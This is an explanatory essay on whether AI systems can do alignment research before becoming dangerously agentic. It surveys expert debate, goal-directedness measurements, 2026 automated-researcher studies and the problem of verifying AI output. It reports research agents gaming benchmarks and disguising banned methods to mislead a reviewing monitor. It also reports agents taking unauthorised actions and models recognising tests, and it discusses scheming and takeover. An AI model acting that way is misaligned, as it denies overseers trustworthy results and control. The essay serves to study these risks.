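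Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, denied that the range would be of any use. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about AIs that outperform the top human experts in AI development, safety research, philosophy and most other research that can be done on a computer. Rogero thought that this competence, combined with the speed and ubiquity of modern models, might be enough to take over the world. He also thought that an AI able to solve alignment could probably wonder why it should. He expected it to notice any misaligned goals it had, because human instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities that the AI has to resolve, and it could not get anything done if it consulted a person about every trade-off.

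Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He thought such AIs could probably take over without becoming more capable if people deployed them widely, treated them as aligned and let industrial development continue for several years. He had never claimed that AIs could fully automate safety research while being too weak to rebel. He thought they were reasonably likely not to scheme, even once they understood their own motives and options, and that more work could improve the odds. Meanwhile, he thought, weaker AIs could do a lot of useful work under human control. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, said he hoped to get useful work from misaligned AIs even if they knew they were misaligned.

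Greenblatt thinks it matters little whether an AI becomes able to solve alignment before it becomes able to rebel, as long as it is not inclined to rebel. Rogero answered that anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need it to solve alignment, which is close to Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg objection. Greenblatt replied that an AI only just good enough to take over the research might be much easier to align than a wildly superhuman one. They were partly using "aligned" in different senses. Rogero meant an AI that would steer entirely towards human values even on reflection, while Greenblatt meant, more modestly, one that robustly pursues the intended aims when people defer to it on safety research.

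How useful a weaker AI could be also depends on what remains to be discovered. In the discussion under Rogero's post, Simon Lermen compared alignment to an excavation. If the site is all sand, many ordinary workers can clear it with shovels. If there is bedrock under the sand, which Lermen thought more likely, they will make progress for a while and then need breakthroughs of genius. An AI capable of those breakthroughs may be far more dangerous than the AIs that did the earlier work.

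*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by contrast, expects AI safety to come from several imperfect layers of protection and a great deal of work on infrastructure, not from one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could discover. It also does not expect a clear gap in time between AI that can do expert-level machine-learning research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. AI systems have very uneven abilities, ranging from middle-school to graduate level depending on the subject, so there will be no single moment when they become capable enough for either research or deployment as agents.

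Ngo hoped that AIs would have uneven abilities, but a lead in research helps only if it lasts long enough for people to use it. Suppose that AIs become useful for alignment research a year before they can seize power. If AI-assisted research then makes progress four times as fast, the year shrinks to three months. In 2021 Yudkowsky mostly expected the period of roughly human-level AGI to last less than five years, and Ngo expected people to spend some of it creating wealth and advancing science.

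Developers could try to get the ability to solve alignment further ahead of dangerous agency by improving the skills that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that this could backfire. Current AIs are bad at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable at tasks where nobody can look up the right answer, and these weaknesses may hold back AI development as much as AI safety. An AI without them would help everyone build more powerful AI, leaving less time for safety plans that are already short of time.

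### Mathematics as a test case

In writing, Ngo argued from the history of AI. Programs had mastered chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected. The chess algorithm was essentially useless for real-world tasks. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

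AI has since become much better at mathematics, and by October 2026 AI systems were producing new results, some with proofs that a computer can check. This fits Ngo's prediction, but it doesn't tell us much about who was right, because Yudkowsky did not predict otherwise. In a comment on Ngo's document, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with an AI designing molecular machinery that factories made of proteins could build. He thought these were different orders of problem, and that it was no coincidence that only the second offers a way to change the world's prospects.

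The way a system finds a proof is better evidence than the proof itself about whether research ability requires agency. A model might write the proof in a single attempt. A simple program might have the model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes a checker. Or an agent might work for days, running calculations, proving smaller results and abandoning approaches that fail. All three could produce the same proof, but only the single attempt would give much support to the idea that research ability can arrive without goal-directed search. Even then, the model's training may have included a lot of such search.

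A superhuman theorem prover might still help with alignment without coming close to solving it. One reader of the dialogue observed that researchers instinctively avoid approaches that depend on statements that look hard to prove. They could explore more freely if a machine could prove those statements for them. Another reader compared a prover that never encounters facts about the real world to an expensive rock. That is too dismissive of its use as a research tool, but such a prover is very unlikely to produce a complete solution.

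### Predictions about reinforcement learning

GPT-3 reassured Ngo in 2021 because it had learned to reason without reinforcement learning in complex environments. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, first to make models reason at length about mathematics and code, and increasingly to train them on long tasks on a computer. Language models could already do some reasoning before this training, but the ones that people now hope will do alignment research have been through it, so Ngo's reason for reassurance does not apply to them.

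He had also assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to AGIs trained primarily through open-ended reinforcement learning, as opposed to reinforcement learning on particular tasks. He thought disaster from these AGIs was a long way off, since feedback on long projects in the real world is very slow and rich artificial environments are hard to create. Yudkowsky didn't think environments would be much of a bottleneck, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

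By this distinction, a coding exercise that ends when a program passes its tests is the less worrying kind of training. Training a model to spend days on a software project, choosing its own intermediate goals, is closer to the kind that worried Ngo. Such training can still be confined to tasks with a definite end, so the model won't necessarily pursue goals after the task is over. But it weakens the claim that research ability will arrive well before the tendency to pursue goals despite obstacles, since developers are now training both at once.

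Yudkowsky's doubts about merely enlarging networks like GPT-3 have a mixed record. One reason was that nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply, as they could with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. He expected the dangerous system to have a dial that made it more dangerous when turned up. Models trained to reason before they answer have something like this dial, because users can give them more time to think. Building them also took more than larger networks. But he also suspected that systems that looked different from GPT would end the world before any GPT came near superintelligence. Today's leading systems still start from pretrained language models, which is closer to what Ngo expected.

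Ngo thought that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. In his view, a system that memorises ever more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction. He admitted that his view deserved less credit because he had formed it after the fact, having been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky replied that one could accept the spectrum and still doubt that exactly this kind of network would keep developing deeper understanding.

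Another alignment researcher once hoped to benefit from language models that were useful but had no goals that could be misaligned. He still thinks this was roughly true of the models of the time, but that he was wrong to expect it to stay true of models capable of research, because overcoming new obstacles takes goal-directedness. In 2026, developers disclosed cases of AI agents doing things people hadn't authorised, which suggests that troublesome forms of agency are already arriving before alignment has been solved.

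### Planning a rhyme

Ngo's example of a poem written with little planning resembles what researchers have observed in a language model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that the model often represented a possible final word for the second line before it began writing that line. In one example the planned word was "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

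A reader could not have told from the finished couplet whether the model had planned the rhyme or stumbled on it at the end. This case shows that models that produce one word at a time can plan further ahead than their method of writing suggests. The plan covered only a line and aimed at a feature of the text, so it fits Ngo's description of looking a few words ahead. It is evidence of planning, but not of a goal in the outside world.

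### How hard models try

If research ability and agency are separable, we should be able to find models that can do a task but don't use their full ability on it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure this, defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures, including the one MacDermott and colleagues proposed, were mostly based on how well a system achieves a goal, so a model that tries hard and fails can look the same as one that doesn't try.

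Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (A − R) / (F − R)

*A* is the model's average result, *R* is the average result of choosing at random, and *F* is the best average result possible for something with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17. If the model averages 16.5, it scores 0.75. A less able model that averages 16 centimetres, the best it can manage, scores 1.

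The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to about 0.2. To estimate *F*, the researchers separately asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block as accurately as in that test and picked the two that seemed tallest.

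Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which required thinking through the possible divisions. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. The program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, even on these simple tasks. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, by a margin too small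 to be certain. Each model scored fairly consistently across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

These results support Ngo's claim that ability and the drive to use it are separate in a language model, but they are weaker evidence about which will come first in future systems. The tests left out models trained to reason at length, because those often invented the environment's replies, and models have since been trained with much more reinforcement learning. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal that the tester sets, so a model could score low because it puts in little effort or is pursuing another goal. If it also puts in little effort on the separate test of its ability, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort.

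*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by combining tests of behaviour with probes, which are attempts to read particular information from a network's internal activity. An agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, so the researchers first tested what it could do. When they then altered its environment, the agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks where it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant features that looked like goals. The agent could therefore pursue intermediate goals, which long research requires, but its surroundings could still distract it.

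A research assistant that stops measuring too early will report wrong results, and one that follows irrelevant cues will waste experiments. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use a measure like theirs in training, either to make models more autonomous or to watch for too much goal-directedness. Developers who want an AI to finish a long alignment project have a reason to raise the score, which would remove some of the separation between ability and drive that Ngo was counting on.

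## What AI agents have done in alignment research

Everitt and colleagues measured how hard models try by having them stack simulated blocks. In 2026, several groups gave agents actual research to do, much of it on alignment, and published the results. Their reports give some idea of which of the six properties of agency the agents used, and whether a system that only answers questions could have done the same work with a person operating the computer.

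### Ten failures with known tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). All ten already had public benchmarks, so an agent could check its own fixes without asking anyone.

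Four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Five more, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing its results. A monitor, another copy of Claude, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored it, and the result went to a shared forum.

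For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model passes 60% of a deception test before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score (0.30 / 0.40). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not do well by ignoring one of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

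For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

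### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

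Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best one. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities, and a single round of feedback might have changed that.

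The study therefore compares people's first guesses with the outcome of a long search. It is good evidence that seeing results helps, as Gwern argued, and weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers. The agents' methods were mostly variations on published ones, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. However, runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

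### How much agency the benchmark work used

These agents pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because their choice of method depended on its effects. On jailbreaks, for example, they switched from training on good answers to training on pairs of better and worse answers once the pairs gave higher scores. They searched for high-scoring methods, planned experiments, and could run code and browse the web. They aimed to change the behaviour of another model, which is a result outside their own calculations.

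Some of the agents also represented their own situation. A review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan, which requires some representation of being under review. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

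These agents mostly did not keep a goal over time on their own. Each round began in a fresh session, and the agents got the goal from the briefing and a memory file. The task did not require a self-model either. In a single test on sycophancy, removing internet access made no detectable difference.

A question-answering system could probably have done the same work. A person would paste in the leaderboard, ask for a training program, run it for half an hour and report the score. If each method took 15 minutes of the person's time, 150 methods would take about 38 hours, and more if the programs needed debugging. The system would lose direct access to a computer, but it would still search over outcomes, because it would see each score and aim for a higher one. It could also still describe a banned method as a permitted one, since that requires only text.

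### Questions that no benchmark can score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model started from.

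Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits, its own computer and access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with the engineering only to fix one software bug. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but that the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions did not follow.

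The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, and when none worked in small tests, it wrote a paper claiming that no such detector was possible. An AI reviewer available to the agents never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and ignored the page limit.

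Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same faults, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The evidence still covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents had no numerical score to raise, which may explain part of the difference from the benchmark study, though the two teams also defined cheating differently.

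This task required properties that the benchmark work did not. An agent on a six-day project has to keep track of its goal and instructions, plan how to divide its time, and understand its own situation well enough to know how much it can do in an hour. These agents had ample means to act but were weak at all three. Other faults, such as misjudging what evidence would convince an expert or failing to think of a new approach after the old one failed, reflected limited ability and had little to do with agency.

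If a person had typed in commands from a question-answering system, the papers would probably have been much the same but taken far longer. A good researcher in that role might have got better results than the agents by pointing out on the first day that the tests were too small. The researcher would then be supplying the judgement that the agents lacked, so success would not show that AI could do the research alone. To get agents to finish such projects unaided, developers have to improve the agents' judgement, make them hold on to goals for longer, and make them keep better track of their own circumstances. The last two changes would also make long schemes more feasible.

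### Other automated researchers

Before the benchmark study, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that uses further training to fix safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with minimal human intervention. It outperformed procedures that do not adapt to results.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem more central to alignment. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with perfect supervision. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. According to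 a secondary account, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The same account reports that the agents did best with varied but vague starting directions, and that overly specific instructions made them less flexible.

Both projects relied on roughly the same properties as the benchmark study, namely a search guided by measured results and the means to run experiments. In either project, a person could in principle have relayed messages between a question-answering system and the computer, although doing so for nine agents would have been slow. The agents also benefited from reading each other's results. In the benchmark study, removing the shared forum cut the score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, based on one run with the forum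 and one without. Working together may also have a drawback, since Anthropic has reported that teams of agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

### The laboratories' own figures

Reports from AI companies suggest that this kind of work is spreading quickly, though the figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, most of which is not about alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents'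 output was high-level planning. Much of this work is therefore closer to a person consulting a system than the word "automated" suggests.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an R&D Automation Index, which grades work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

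The independent evaluator METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

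### Each generation aligning the next

These results encourage people who want to start with an alignment MVP and have each generation of AI help align the next. Bowkis and colleagues note that the plan can fail if the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research, or if the agents and human researchers cannot find a way to align the next generation. In the second case, people at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody notices.

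Chen and colleagues tried something close to one step of this plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index (158 against 156). The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

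Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the audit score may overstate how well the new model would behave elsewhere. People also chose the failures and supplied the test, and Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether the new model was safe to use. The experiment shows that a model can do much of the training work for a stronger one when people already know what to look for. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures will have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test.

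The full plan works only if every step works. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would all go well only about 60% of the time. Better agents might improve the odds at later steps, but a misaligned agent could make every later step worse. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach fully automated self-improvement with aligned systems.

### Whether companies would spend the labour

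The plan also assumes that companies will use their automated researchers for alignment. Critics point out that AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, yet assign most of their researchers to making models more capable. A company with human-level AI would probably have a competitor a few months behind, so it would have the same reason to put capability first. Its leaders might answer that the danger will be much more obvious by then. The critics reply that companies that intend to change their priorities later could show it by giving safety more weight now.

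A company might not have to change its priorities much. If it always gives 5% of its research labour to alignment, and AI multiplies the total by 20, alignment gets 20 times as much labour. This is enough if the problem's difficulty does not grow faster than the labour. Alignment might even gain more than capability research, if a shortage of computing power slows capability research more. But Chen and colleagues expect feedback to come more slowly in alignment. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, whereas some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days.

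Anthropic's figures partly support the critics. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety. The share was higher for research driven by AI, at about 12%, but most of that research was still on other topics. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

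OpenAI's experience in August suggests that when a company restricts a dangerous model, much of the computing power moves to its other models. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, its most capable model, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. OpenAI found that increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. The figures do not separate safety work from other work, but they show that restricting one model does not by itself move resources to alignment.

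Some proposals would therefore regulate how companies divide their resources. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated research passes a danger threshold, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log what they use their computers for. In their example, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 66% to 20%.

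Such a rule has to distinguish capability research from alignment research, even though the same agents can do both and many results are useful for both. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer a more complicated one, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else.

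## Whether people could check the answer

If people could tell a good solution to alignment from a bad one by examining it, they would have much less reason to care whether an agent had produced it. They could ask several systems, throw away the answers that failed inspection and use one that passed. This would work only if checking an answer is easier than finding one, and easy enough for the people doing it.

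### Checking and finding

In many subjects, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that proving a large number prime takes a lot of computation, but the computer can also produce a certificate that others can verify quickly.

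In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike applies the principle to AI supervision. People miss many bugs when they read code. But if a model points to a line and describes an input that makes it fail, they can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that this would not rescue plans to use AI for alignment. In his view, a powerful AI considers options that people don't think of, and its outputs act on a world that people only partly understand. He compared this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. He argued that if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI is much weaker than humans in that subject. He concluded that no output is both powerful enough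 to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking an answer is much easier than finding one in virtually every area of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that confirming general relativity was much easier than inventing it. He thought the same was true of alignment ideas, particularly if they had to come with a convincing justification.

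Relativity shows that people can check ideas they could not have come up with themselves. The example is less useful against Yudkowsky's point about consequences, because physicists could confirm the theory without foreseeing everything people would do with it, whereas anyone who checks a recipe for building a powerful AI has to foresee what that AI will do.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an example from computing where checking is harder than generating. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. The post argues that many people expect checking to be easier because their intuitions come from NP, which is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. One reply is that a customer who asks for a program that stops can reject an obscure one and ask for another. People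 could likewise reject any alignment proposal they can't follow, but they would then reject a correct solution if nobody could explain it simply.

Other critics say that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. A beginner can test whether a program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a wider disagreement about AI to the single question of whether solutions are generally easy to verify.

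Even if Christiano is right that checking a solution is easier than finding one, checking could still take too long. Suppose a solution would take experts 100,000 person-years to find and 1,000 to check. A thousand experts would then need a year to check it, and somebody else might build a dangerous AI in the meantime.

### A proof, an experiment and an argument

How much checking helps depends on the kind of answer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before finding a flaw. A computer that required every step in formal notation would have rejected the proof, so Christiano's claim is very strong for proofs that a machine can check. People would still have to judge for themselves whether the theorem defines "aligned" correctly. Programmers have a similar problem,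 since writing a complete formal description of what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program.

People can check an experiment by repeating it. If an AI reports that a new training method cuts a model's rate of deception from 40% to 5%, another laboratory can try the method, and a result of 38% would cast serious doubt on the claim. Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results and invented data, but it also repeats any fault in the design. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Every laboratory that reran the file might get the same falsely reassuring result.

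Nobody can safely run the most informative experiment, which would be to give a superhuman AI a real opportunity to take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky emphasises that people have to succeed the first time an AI has such an opportunity, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees, but argues that people can still learn something beforehand. They can build small models with known alignment failures and see which remedies work, but they cannot observe in advance whether those remedies will work on an AI that could take over.

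Some answers would have to rest on a conceptual argument, such as one concluding that a model which refuses small opportunities to gain power will also refuse a large one. People can look for gaps and counterexamples, but no result will settle whether the argument is right before they have to rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Checking a conceptual argument may well be easier than inventing a good one, as Christiano believes, but people can be confidently wrong about one for decades. Yudkowsky's doubts about whether people could check an AI's answer are most convincing for this kind of answer.

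### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and people usually do some of both. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, someone can try to follow the physics, or can look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other experts reviewed it.

The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has carefully hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee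 isn't hiding any.

Researchers usually have such reasons to trust their colleagues. They have fewer reasons to trust an AI, so a standard of review that is adequate for human research may be too weak for AI research of the same quality. Agency matters here because evidence about the process can partly replace inspection of the output. If people had good evidence that a system has no goals its answers could serve, they could inspect those answers less thoroughly.

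AI can help with both kinds of judgement. To judge outputs, people can have AIs break a large question into smaller ones, argue opposite sides before a human judge, or imitate careful human evaluations at greater speed. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith doubts that they would let a huge team of average online workers evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were divided very finely. But the research he wants to evaluate is only at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's work.

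To judge the process, people can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or examine its internal activity. Behaviour is poor evidence if a model can recognise a test. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, declined to give a formal alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's outputs had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

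### Automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they ask whether some measurement improved, such as a language model's accuracy at predicting text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. These questions require judgement, but people can keep correcting that judgement with experiments and formal methods. In "conceptual research", people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

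Carlsmith's categories sort research by how people can check it, regardless of how hard it is to invent. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in his sense because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. The agents that trained bad behaviour out of small models were trying to raise a number. Much other work resembles normal science. For example, researchers test whether a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways. Carlsmith thinks this kind of research has advantages over biology or neuroscience, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. Conceptual work includes describing threats that have not yet appeared and deciding what a body of evidence implies about safety.

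He proposes automating the empirical work first and using large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who are not experts in string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the AI, using different oversight methods. Comparing their answers with the known results would show which methods led them to correct answers.

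Philosophy rarely has agreed answers, so Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether oversight methods help people find them. Researchers could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Or they could create a simulated society, have AIs predict its future, and run it to check the predictions.

These experiments would show whether a checking method works on questions to which someone knows the answer. People would still have to judge whether it works on questions about superhuman AI, and that judgement is itself conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case for an alignment MVP would be at least partly conceptual. His proposal can give people better evidence and reduce how far they have to extrapolate from it, but it cannot remove the need to extrapolate.

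Planted mistakes could also test the researchers who would supervise automated alignment work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty outputs without warning them and see which flaws they catch. If they missed simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch complex ones. The post's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

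### Why capability research is easier to score

An AI that makes models more capable can often find out quickly whether it has succeeded. It trains a model, runs a benchmark, changes the method and tries again. Developers can use the same feedback to train AIs to do this work better. Alignment researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they want to know how it will behave when it could do serious harm. If AI automates whatever people can score most easily, capability research will speed up first.

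Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies want AI to do many things that are hard to score, from designing products to curing cancer. This gives them a strong incentive to develop better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could also use. Capability research needs judgement about which experiments are worth running, so bad evaluation will slow it down too.

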